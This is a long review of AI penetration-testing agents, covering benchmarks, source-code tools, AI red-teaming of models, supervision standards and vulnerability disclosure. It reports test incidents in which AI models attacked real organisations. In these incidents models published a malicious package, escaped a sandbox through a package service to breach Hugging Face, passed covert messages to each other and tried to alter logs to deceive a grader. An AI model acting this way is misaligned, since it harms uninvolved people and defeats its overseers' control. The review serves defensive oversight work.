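The study's abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost almost as much as a professional. The costs for both versions include only model fees, not the researcher who watched every session or the IT employee who monitored the network. However, the professionals in this study received up to $200 an hour, so the saving depends heavily on which professional rate is used.

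The clearest gap between people and ARTEMIS involved TinyPilot, a device for controlling a computer through a web page. Eight of the ten professionals found that it let them take over Windows machines. ARTEMIS struggled to operate the graphical page, so it searched online for known problems with the product, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. But working from the command line also helped it. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose login page would not load in modern browsers. None of the six professionals who had found the same flaw on a newer server found it on the old one.

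Afterwards, Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each flaw with at least one level of hint, but needed the most detailed hint to find a way to steal logins from a database. This suggests that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising where to attack than carrying out the attack.

The result is still only a rough guide to professional work. The test was shorter than most penetration tests, which last one or two weeks, and the IT staff knew about it and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The study had too few participants for meaningful statistical tests, and the researchers who devised the scoring had also built ARTEMIS.

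### Newer models

The models are now old. The experiment took place in 2025, and the strongest models included Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 Pro (Jones, 2025, *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*). Later comparisons with people are scarce. In a survey of research on security agents, only 12% of assessments included one (*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, 2026).

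*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a more recent comparison from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. Teams that used AI solved challenges faster, but the best human team solved more of them than the best AI team. These challenges are prepared puzzles, so they leave out much of the noise of a real network.

Tests without human competitors suggest that models have improved quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that the security company Forescout tested 50 models. In 2025, 55% failed basic tasks in finding flaws and 93% failed to exploit them. In 2026, all completed the basic flaw-finding tasks and half could produce a working attack on their own. Forescout also used AI to find four previously unknown flaws in OpenNDS, which is network software, including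 one in code that its researchers had already examined by hand.

AI systems are also getting better at long attacks. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. The news site gentic.news reports that the institute also used a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in three. These results are second-hand, but they fit the review's finding that agents have trouble linking one stage of an attack to the next.

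In November 2026 the company A Security tested seven models on specially built web applications, each containing 14 planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and cost $0.81 per validated finding, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek also strayed from its assigned lead most often, on at least 4.5% of leads, which could take a tester outside its scope.

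Those percentages probably overstate the models' ability. A Security gave each model the same list of 100 leads, which spared them much of the work of deciding where to look, ARTEMIS's main difficulty. The prices also exclude discovery and reporting. A 2026 model would very likely beat ARTEMIS's 2025 score, but none of these tests measures how it would compare with professionals on a live network.

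### Testing with the source code

A tester that has the source code can read it to map the target. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) presents a free tool from the company Knostic that does this in six stages. Korda and Evron ran the tool on eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

| What remained after each stage | All eight projects | OpenSSL |
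|---|---|---|
| Functions in the code | 64,132 | 15,232 |
| Functions that outside input can reach | 2,281 | 390 |
| Judged exposed to attack | 586 | 49 |
| Flagged as possibly vulnerable | 376 | 28 |
| Passed adversarial verification | 190 | 3 |
| Reproduced by running an attack | 144 | 1 |

Before any AI model reads the code, OpenAnt uses conventional program analysis to exclude functions that appear unreachable. This step removes more code than any later one. The whole evaluation cost $1,461, and Korda and Evron estimate that it would have cost about $23,700 without this step. The risk is that OpenAnt will not examine a function that the analysis wrongly treats as unreachable.

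Adversarial verification is the most distinctive stage. The model must act as a remote attacker who has only a web browser, without an administrator's password or access to the server. It must try several routes before deciding the code is safe, because early versions often stopped after one. It records each step and what blocked it. A finding counts only if the attack harms someone other than the attacker, which excludes cases where users can only damage their own data.

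Korda and Evron report that the verification stage eliminated 49.5% of the flagged findings. The true share could be higher, because this stage also re-examines code judged safe in the previous stage, and some of the 190 remaining findings may have come from that code. Claude Opus 4 did both the flagging and the verification, so it could also have made the same mistake in both stages.

The last stage gives stronger evidence. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, writes an attack for each surviving finding and runs it in an isolated environment. The attacks succeeded for 144 of the 190 findings. Of the rest, 24 were inconclusive, 13 did not reproduce, and nine hit errors or blocks. But the model also builds the environment, so a success is convincing only if it behaves like the real software.

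Korda and Evron did not measure how many flaws OpenAnt misses. They argue that models may have memorised the public collections of known flaws that such a measurement would use. The objection is reasonable, but without that measurement a user can't tell what a clean result means. Two workflow tools, Flowise and n8n, account for 147 of the 190 findings, so the totals are weaker evidence about other kinds of software.

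### The AI Cyber Challenge and its entrants

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had tested AI systems on source code at a larger scale in the AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. They searched real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models.

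Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found flaws that nobody had planted, and DARPA first counted 18 of these. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom built the winning system, later put the number at 25.

To see how much the AI models had contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, without an AI model, on the same programs in a laboratory. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The contest systems found 22 that it had missed, many of which could be triggered only by input that had a complicated format or passed a logical check. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that gave the systems a recent code change to examine, so AI models seem especially useful when a tester can point them at new code.

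Much of the ranking depended on reliability. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits, a security company. Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori stopped making much progress partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system could have finished in the top three by applying standard techniques reliably.

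In their laboratory work, they also gave two coding agents the planted flaws to repair. Experts read the patches that passed every automatic check and found that 38% to 46% were wrong. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause.

The teams published all seven systems, but other people largely couldn't use them because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a way to run the systems on other computers. Using the winning system, they found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them highly severe.

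By March 2026 the entrants had also used their tools to find 83 flaws in more than 30 other software projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reports. They first had to change the tools to write reports that people could read and to accept a wider range of inputs. Theori now sells its system, and Trail of Bits has built a new one for medical devices. Trail of Bits also works with OpenAI on a programme that had listed 1,995 findings in 68 projects by 25 October 2026, 1,316 of them still without a fix, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026).

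### AI testers against AI models

An AI tester can also attack another AI model by trying to make it produce something it should refuse. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent from their security company, Dreadnode. A person tells the agent in ordinary language what to test. The agent then chooses the methods, writes the code, runs the attacks and sorts the results.

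Dheekonda and colleagues tried their agent on Llama Scout, a model Meta released in April 2025, with 68 goals such as obtaining malicious software or biased text. The agent carried out 674 attacks, with 7,727 separate attempts, in about three hours, and nobody wrote any code by hand. The researchers say such work used to take weeks, but they did not compare their agent with expert testers. They expect a full assessment to take days.

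The reported 85% success rate appears to count some refusals as successes. It matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks, but Llama Scout fully complied in only 401 attacks (59.5%) and partly complied in another 20, so at least 152 findings must come from attacks that it refused. Exactly 152 findings have the lowest severity rating, which suggests that these are the refusals. About 60% is a better estimate, though it still depends on the judge.

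An attack that produces only text has no simple test of success, so the AI model Kimi K2 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it met the attacker's goal. Kimi K2 had also written the attacks, so the same mistake about what counts as success could affect both the attacks and the scores.

Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges can overrate severity, for example by counting a heavily qualified answer as full compliance. Their system lets a person correct a verdict and updates the totals, but they give no error rate for the judge. A high score does not always mean great harm, since one attack scored a perfect 1.0 for obtaining a job advertisement in gendered language.

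Evidence is mixed on whether automation outperforms people. Dheekonda and colleagues cite an analysis of 214,271 attacks on AI systems, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But participants chose their own approach, so the more skilled ones may have been more likely to automate. Nasr and colleagues found that people outperformed automation in their tests of defences.

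Some AI testers refuse legitimate work. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda says that the agent's model sometimes treated the user's request as harmful and refused to prepare the attack. The most carefully trained models refused on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons. Dreadnode chose a Kimi model because of these refusals. A team may therefore have to choose an AI tester for its willingness to carry out the tests instead of its skill, and could end up with the weakest coverage of the most dangerous subjects.

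The scaffold affects refusals too. ARTEMIS never refused, although it used the same models as the two agents that did refuse. This helps testers, but it also means a model's refusals may not stop a determined attacker. OpenAI restricts access instead. Exame describes a version of OpenAI's Daybreak programme that gives verified organisations more advanced models for authorised security research.

### What AI testers do well and badly

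AI testers can investigate many leads quickly. ARTEMIS could start a sub-agent as soon as a scan turned up something interesting, and it ran as many as eight at once. One of the professionals, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, which sells an AI testing system, told Cybersecurity Dive that AI now does in hours what used to take several people six months. ARTEMIS's results are better evidence that AI speeds up the work than that it does so by this much.

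AI systems can also repeat a test cheaply, which helps because their results vary. In A Security's test, GLM-5.3 found 86% of the flaws per run, but over three runs it found every flaw at least once. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes repeated, cumulative runs in its method for comparing AI testers. Repeating a test doesn't help with flaws that the model never recognises.

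AI systems work best on familiar kinds of weakness. TrendAI (2026), a security vendor, claims a 97% success rate on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 confirmed flaws in open-source software. The result is impressive even if some of those flaws were in the models' training data, but it is little evidence of how well the systems would do on flaws that nobody has described yet.

Business rules are harder to test because a program can break one without showing an error. A shop might allow each customer to use a discount once, and a program that forgets the rule will simply accept it twice. Aggarwal and Singh, in *Stanford’s Test Proves the Point*, argue that the ARTEMIS study shows a human advantage in this area. They work for HackerOne, which sells a combination of human and AI testing. Their main examples are database attacks and malicious scripts planted in web pages, which are among the best-known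 kinds of flaw and have little to do with business rules. ARTEMIS also found both when given hints.

Some evidence points the other way. Missing permission checks were the largest category in OpenAnt's results, with 29 of the 190 findings, and OpenAnt reproduced 21 of the 29. Cybersecurity Dive also reports that AI has been particularly useful for finding logic errors that older tools would not flag. Having the source code probably helps, because a tester can see that one function lacks a check that similar functions make.

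But source code doesn't always show what the software is supposed to do. Korda and Evron say OpenAnt is not designed to find flaws caused by a missing feature, a broken specification or a complicated interaction between several parts. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, new combinations of flaws and deceptions that depend heavily on context. An AI tester may do better if its instructions state the rules, such as which users may see which records. A general request to look for security problems probably won't be enough, since a similar reminder barely helped the coding agents in LSCBench protect private data.

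## How people supervise AI testers

Clear instructions help an AI tester, but someone has to write them and make sure the tester follows them. Nobody can monitor every action of a system that runs eight sub-agents at once, as ARTEMIS did. So before a test, people need to settle which decisions the AI tester may make alone.

### Decisions to delegate and decisions to keep

An AI tester can safely make a decision alone if a mistake would do little harm and somebody could undo it. But only a system's owner can give permission to attack it, however capable the AI tester is.

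| Decision | What the AI tester can do alone | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | List the machines and services it can reach | Which of them it may attack, and when |
| Live systems | Attack an isolated copy | Whether to attack the real service, and with which accounts |
| Risky actions | Read data and make changes that it can undo | Whether to delete, overwrite or publish anything |
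| Severity | Propose a rating and give its evidence | The rating that sets the order of repairs |
| Disclosure | Draft a report | Who outside the company hears of the flaw, and when |
| Stopping | Stop itself | Whether to stop the test, and whether it may start again |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026) requires a written declaration of scope for every test. The declaration must name who authorised the test, the legal or contractual basis, and the permitted targets and times. The standard also treats every test as capable of irreversible damage unless someone has declared otherwise.

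People need to decide severity because AI judges sometimes get it wrong, and a wrong rating can leave a serious flaw at the bottom of the repair list. Disclosure also needs a person because the flaw may be in another company's component, and a careless report could reach attackers before that company has a fix.

A test should be easy to stop and hard to restart, because an unnecessary stop only wastes some time, but a missed one can make someone outside the test lose their data. The Cloud Security Alliance's standard requires that at least the target's owner and any separate evaluator be able to stop a test, and that the AI tester not have sole control over whether a stop order takes effect.

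### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

In 2026 several AI models attacked real organisations during tests that should have been harmless. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and two days later Anthropic began to search the records of its own security tests. It went through 141,006 runs and by 24 July had found three incidents, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic published the results on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

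All three incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into another machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but didn't limit where they could look for the text. The machines were actually online because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Neither company knew this until the July review.

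Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because Irregular's fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model wrote in its reasoning at some point that the company was real, but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in an exercise document for staff to install a software package that did not exist. The model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its systems.

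An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The July review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. In September Anthropic explained that its first search had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Claude reviewed 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and Anthropic found no other case as serious. This is reassuring, but Claude was checking other Claude models for misbehaviour and could have shared some of their errors of judgement.

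Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had said the incidents were closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the record and added clearer signs that the internet was real, its behaviour barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when it saw hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Supervisors therefore can't rely on a model's own account of where it is and what it may do.

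An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute had a different cause. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The model had deliberately been given internet access for that test. Meta has also said that one of its own models broke into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

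### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident took place in the company's own research network, and its models had to break out of their environment to reach the internet. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI describes the general instructions it uses in such tests as lightweight and generic. The instructions in its coding product also encourage agents to stay within bounds.

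The agents could not contact the internet directly, but they could fetch software packages through a shared internal service. In May, agents began using this service to leave messages for one another. They later exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online and look for answers to the test. The search led them to Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories.

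People had several chances to intervene:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents got online through the package service | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this at about the time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed security tests on 7 July |
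| 8 July | Agents got online again | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity in the research network | OpenAI stopped the test and traced the intrusion to its own agents |

Hugging Face therefore noticed first, although it did not know whose AI system was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any OpenAI data. Three days later, OpenAI found that its agents had collected credentials matching ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

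On 27 June, the monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly linked the activity to the test and to the agents' messages. Yet the test continued, and OpenAI says that in early July the leaders of incident response still did not appreciate how much the messages mattered. The company needed a rule for when to stop a test and someone clearly responsible for ordering the stop, because better detection alone would not have solved this problem.

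Tasks that the agents could not solve made the problem worse. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent trained not to give up is likely to try something else when it cannot solve a task as intended.

### Controls that follow from the incidents

Both companies had switched off the filters that block hacking in their released products, because a filtered model would not show its full ability. That left the test environment as the main protection, and it failed in different ways.

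**Boundaries outside the model.** Unlike an instruction, a network rule works regardless of what the model concludes about its situation or whether it chooses to comply. Instructions still help. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product reduced the rate at which a model attacked outside systems by more than 99%. Anthropic now wants scope written as an order, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than a claim that may turn out to be false.

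The boundary also has to cover everything the model can reach indirectly. OpenAI had blocked direct access to the internet, but its agents could get around the block through the package service. The company has since added two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work and moved that work into virtual machines. *Safety Controls*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, warns against enforcing limits inside the agent's own program, where the agent can remove them.

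Anthropic and Irregular could have found the open connection by trying to reach an outside address before the test. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation. It also wants the model being tested to try to escape first, without internet access and under close supervision, and to stop and report if it succeeds. The escape attempt would be a better check for a case like OpenAI's, where there was no open connection to find.

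**Test scenarios should use names that cannot match real ones.** Internet standards reserve endings such as ".test" and ".example", which nobody can register. A fictional company with such an address could not have led Opus 4.7 to a real company. An unused name with an ordinary ending is not safe, because the model can register it, as the Mythos 5 case shows. A scenario that mentions software packages needs its own package registry inside the sealed environment.

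Anthropic asks partners to confirm that each task can be solved within the permitted scope. The January incident suggests that an AI tester should also have a working command for ending its task, and should not lose credit for using it when the task is broken.

People who supervise AI testers need complete logs. Anthropic could investigate events from January because it had kept the records, but it had usually run automated reviews only on a sample, after the tests had finished. The runs in its four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had time to act. Logs also need to be stored where the agents can't change them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to deceive the automatic grader, but none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its monitors read.

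OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also working on a system that would end a test if nobody answers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OWASP's guide suggests a faster standard for AI testers, in which they start no new actions after five seconds and have closed every connection after 60.

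Anthropic has gone further towards automatic stopping. Its new monitor blocks an action before it runs if the model appears to be breaking out or has unexpectedly reached the internet, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic tested its live monitors on records of its incidents and found that they reliably caught the behaviour. But a separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Monitors should therefore compare a model's actions and network traffic with the written scope, regardless of the model's explanation for them.

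This matters for OpenAI, which has greatly expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The claim may well be true, but OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident, so it is weak evidence that the system would catch the next one in time. The monitoring is also expensive, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

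### Three ways to divide the work

These controls limit the damage an AI tester can do, but people still have to decide how closely to supervise it. They can approve every step, approve only certain steps, or let it run and stop it when something goes wrong.

Supervising an AI tester takes the most time when a person must approve every step. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from one weekend of the intrusion. At 30 seconds each, approving that many steps would take about 142 hours, which would require three people working day and night all weekend.

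The typical failure is that a reviewer gets used to saying yes when nearly every request is harmless, and 30 seconds is too short to understand an unusual one. Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. A single step can also look harmless on its own. Mythos 5 had to open an email account before it could publish its package, and a reviewer who saw only that request might have approved it. This arrangement makes sense for a short first trial of a new AI tester, or for a system so fragile that any mistake would be serious.

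Approval at set gates takes much less time because the AI tester needs permission only for certain kinds of action. OWASP's guide lets low-impact actions run automatically. It suggests allowing 15 minutes for a decision on medium-impact actions and 30 minutes on high-impact ones, which need someone more senior. Critical actions need a senior person's approval and an operator present. If a test produced 20 requests and each took ten minutes, people would spend a little over three hours on them. Keeping someone with enough authority available to answer may be a greater burden than reviewing the requests.

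Approval gates fail when a dangerous action does not look like one that needs approval. The AI tester may describe the action wrongly, or reach a harmful result through several steps that each fall below the approval threshold. For the most autonomous systems and for tests that could do irreversible damage, the Cloud Security Alliance's standard requires the gate for a chain of actions to match the worst result the chain could reach and to apply before the first step. In separate advice, the Alliance also recommends requiring approval for ambiguous actions as well as risky ones.

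A person who monitors tests and can halt them spends little time on each one, because they can watch several at once. But somebody always has to be on duty, and covering all 168 hours of a week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness.

It typically fails as it did at OpenAI on 27 June, when the alert arrived but the test continued. It can also be too slow. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. At the average rate of the Hugging Face intrusion, about 350 recorded events would occur in that hour, compared with three or four in the 35 seconds that the halt itself takes. OpenAI could therefore save far more time by deciding sooner than by making the halt faster.

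For most tests, it seems best to let the AI tester work freely on an isolated copy while a monitor watches it, and to have a person approve any action that is irreversible or touches a live system.

### An example with 40 services

Suppose a company runs 40 services that coding agents wrote, such as a login page, a refund system and an internal search tool. Five development teams look after eight services each, and all five report to the head of development.

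| Job | Who does it | Reports to | Could this person report to the head of development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissions the tests and pays for them | Chief risk officer | Chief executive | No |
| Approves the scope | Head of security | Chief risk officer | No |
| Operates the AI tester | A security engineer | Head of security | No |
| Confirms findings | A second security engineer | Head of security | No |
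| Repairs the flaws | The team that looks after the service | Head of development | Yes |

The head of development has deadlines to meet and could use any of the first four jobs to protect them. The budget holder can cancel a test when a project runs late. The person who approves the scope can leave out the weakest service, and the person who confirms findings can dismiss a real flaw as a false alarm. An operator can stop following up inconvenient leads, which is the hardest of these to detect. In IEEE's terms, the company needs testing that is managerially and financially independent of development, as well as technically independent.

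A smaller company might have to borrow its operator from a development team. That is tolerable if the person did not work on the service under test and the full logs go straight to the security engineer who confirms findings.

The head of security still consults the development teams before approving the scope, because they know what a test could break. The teams can also stop a test at any time, but each stop is reported to the chief risk officer the same day, and only the head of security can restart the test. Without these rules, a team could stop a test to avoid bad news. The head of security could also make the tests too narrow, so the chief risk officer receives a list of every service left out of scope.

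Six of the 40 services handle logins, payments or personal data, and the company tests those monthly and the other 34 every three months. That makes 208 tests a year, or four a week. The company runs the week's four tests together in one ten-hour shift so the operator can watch them all. If each test produces five requests for approval and each request takes ten minutes, the head of security and a deputy spend about three hours and 20 minutes a week on them. Approving every step would take about 67 hours a week if each test had 2,000 steps and each step took 30 seconds.

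For the refund system, the head of security approves attacks on a copy with invented customers and no connection to the bank. Before the test, the operator tries to reach an outside address from inside the copy, then checks that the stop works by starting and halting a harmless job. The AI tester finds that it can get the same refund twice and asks to try this on the live system. The head of security refuses because the test on the copy is already sufficient evidence. The second engineer confirms the flaw by repeating the attack from the written steps, without relying on the AI tester's account, and reports it to the development team.

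### Comparing the example with published guidance

OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS, 2026) covers this kind of arrangement. According to the *APTS* overview, the standard applies to testing systems that companies build for themselves as well as to commercial ones. It has 173 requirements in three tiers, with 72 in the basic tier.

| What OWASP requires | Tier | Does the example meet it? |
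|---|---|---|
| A record of who may decide what | Basic | Yes |
| A human decision before any irreversible action | Basic | Yes |
| An immediate way to stop the test | Basic | Yes, and the operator tries it first |
| A safe default when nobody answers a request in time | Basic | Not yet |
| A list of permitted actions, enforced outside the model | Basic | Not yet |
| A check of the target's condition after the test | Basic | Not yet |
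| More than one person who can stop the test, with a proper handover | Second | Partly |

The missing safeguards are fairly easy to add. The company can treat an unanswered request as a refusal, set the software that runs the AI tester to reject any action not on an approved list, and compare each copy with its original state afterwards. Fixing the gap in the last row requires more staff. The development teams can stop a test, but nobody can take over from an operator who has been watching four tests for ten hours. A second operator should take over halfway through the shift.

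The Cloud Security Alliance's standard, published on 4 November 2026, is stricter about halting tests. Somebody must test the whole process, from a person giving the order to the attack stopping, because a stop button may not be connected to anything. The AI tester must also stop if its monitoring or logging fails. The example needs that rule too, because otherwise a broken monitor would leave four tests running unsupervised.

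The two standards differ on independence. OWASP lets a company assess itself, while the Cloud Security Alliance requires an evaluator independent of the AI tester's vendor for its stronger claims. A company's own security engineers would meet that condition if the company bought its AI tester, but not if it built the tester and wanted customers to rely on the results. Whichever standard a company uses, it still needs to keep the testers separate from the head of development. The US government's rule on testers' conflicts of interest also supports this separation.

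Both standards are at an early stage. OWASP's is version 0.1.0, and nobody certifies compliance with it. The Cloud Security Alliance cannot issue certificates for its standard until it has published several companion documents. All four people the Alliance names as lead authors and contributors work for one security vendor, Terra Security, although the standard says that a document written by a market participant should not be presented as neutral. The requirements for halting and authorisation are sensible whoever wrote them, but a buyer has more reason to be cautious about the rules for when an AI tester's results can replace a human tester's.

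## How findings are confirmed and repaired

The company in the last example had one refund flaw to confirm and its own engineers to repair it. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and change, are looked after by maintainers, many of them volunteers. One such project is curl, a data-transfer program built into phones, cars and servers worldwide. In late October 2026 its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Daniel's week* (2026) that it was receiving about ten vulnerability reports a day.

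### From report to repair

A report normally goes through six steps, and AI now does part of the work in each.

| Step | Who is responsible | What AI does now |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | The reporter, then the maintainers | Often writes an exploit, a working attack that triggers the flaw |
| Remove duplicates | The maintainers | Compares findings, but can merge flaws that only look alike |
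| Rate the severity | The maintainers, usually with the reporter | Suggests a rating, often too high |
| Disclose the flaw | The reporter and the maintainers | Drafts the report |
| Patch it | The maintainers | Suggests a patch, sometimes a usable one |
| Retest | The maintainers and, after release, anyone | Repeats the attack and looks for similar flaws nearby |

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how seven experienced maintainers confirmed and repaired reported flaws in curl. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) Several of them would spend hours or days on a report that looked plausible. If the flaw was real, they agreed on its severity with the reporter and wrote a first patch, partly to check that they had understood the problem.

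AI has helped most with the first step. Stenberg writes that producing a working demonstration used to be a very complicated part of reporting a flaw and now takes "a prompt or two". Anton Arapov of OpenSSL says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that an engineer who receives a real exploit can verify the flaw right away.

AI-written patches still need human work. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), when Anthropic sent curl a batch of AI-written reports in November, some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work out the fix. One report had the problem backwards, and its patch would have created the vulnerability the report described. Repeating the original attack is not enough to confirm a fix, because the cause of the flaw may remain. Stenberg says in *Do minor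 curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that researchers now use AI models to look for what each newly announced fix missed.

Under coordinated disclosure, the details of a flaw stay private until users can install a fixed version, according to the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026). Even the title of a public code change can reveal a flaw. The finder usually sets a deadline so that a developer can't ignore the report indefinitely. Anthropic's deadline has been 90 days. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for the rest and seven for any that attackers are already using. Maintainers who are making progress can get short extensions.

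### Why a good tool can raise mostly false alarms

Suppose a program has 10,000 places where a flaw could be, and 20 of them contain one. A tool catches 80% of the real flaws, which is 16. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,980 places, which is about 100. The maintainers get about 116 reports, of which only 14% are real.

In general, if a share *b* of places contain a flaw, and the tool flags a share *s* of the flawed places and a share *f* of the sound ones, the share of reports that are real is

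*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When flaws are rare, the false alarm rate *f* affects the share of correct reports far more than the detection rate *s* does. If a tool caught every flaw but had the same 1% false alarm rate, only 17% of its reports would be correct.

Replaying each reported exploit on a clean copy of the program removes most of the false alarms. Suppose the replay succeeds for 90% of the real flaws and 2% of the false alarms:

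| | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the code | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
| Reports from the tool | 16 | 99.8 | 14% |
| Reports left after replay | 14.4 | 2.0 | 88% |

Confirmation also loses 1.6 real flaws, perhaps because they depend on timing or on hardware that the copy lacks. In the false alarms that remain, the program often does what the report describes, but that behavior is intended. In May 2026 a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and the team accepted one. Three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

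The base rate also falls as a project improves. If only four of the 10,000 places contained a flaw, the same tool would produce about 103 reports, three of them real. A scanner that does well on neglected code may therefore look much worse on a project like curl, which other AI tools had already searched.

### What the reviewing costs

Reviewing 300 reports a week at half an hour each takes 150 hours, or nearly four people's full working time. If 14% are real, as in the example, reviewers spend about three and a half hours per real flaw. Replaying the exploits first would leave about 43 reports, which would take 21 hours to read, but reviewers would miss four of the 41 real flaws.

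Half an hour per report is optimistic. The website coclaw cites Stenberg's July 2025 estimate that each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. At that rate, ten reports a day would take 105 to 840 hours a week, while seven people working 40 hours each have 280. Reports with working exploits are probably quicker to check than those of 2025, but their length slows checking down. Stenberg complains that nearly every AI-written report is hundreds of lines long and repetitive.

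These hours cover only deciding whether a flaw is real. Somebody then has to write the patch, find out which versions are affected and publish an advisory.

### Better reports, and more of them

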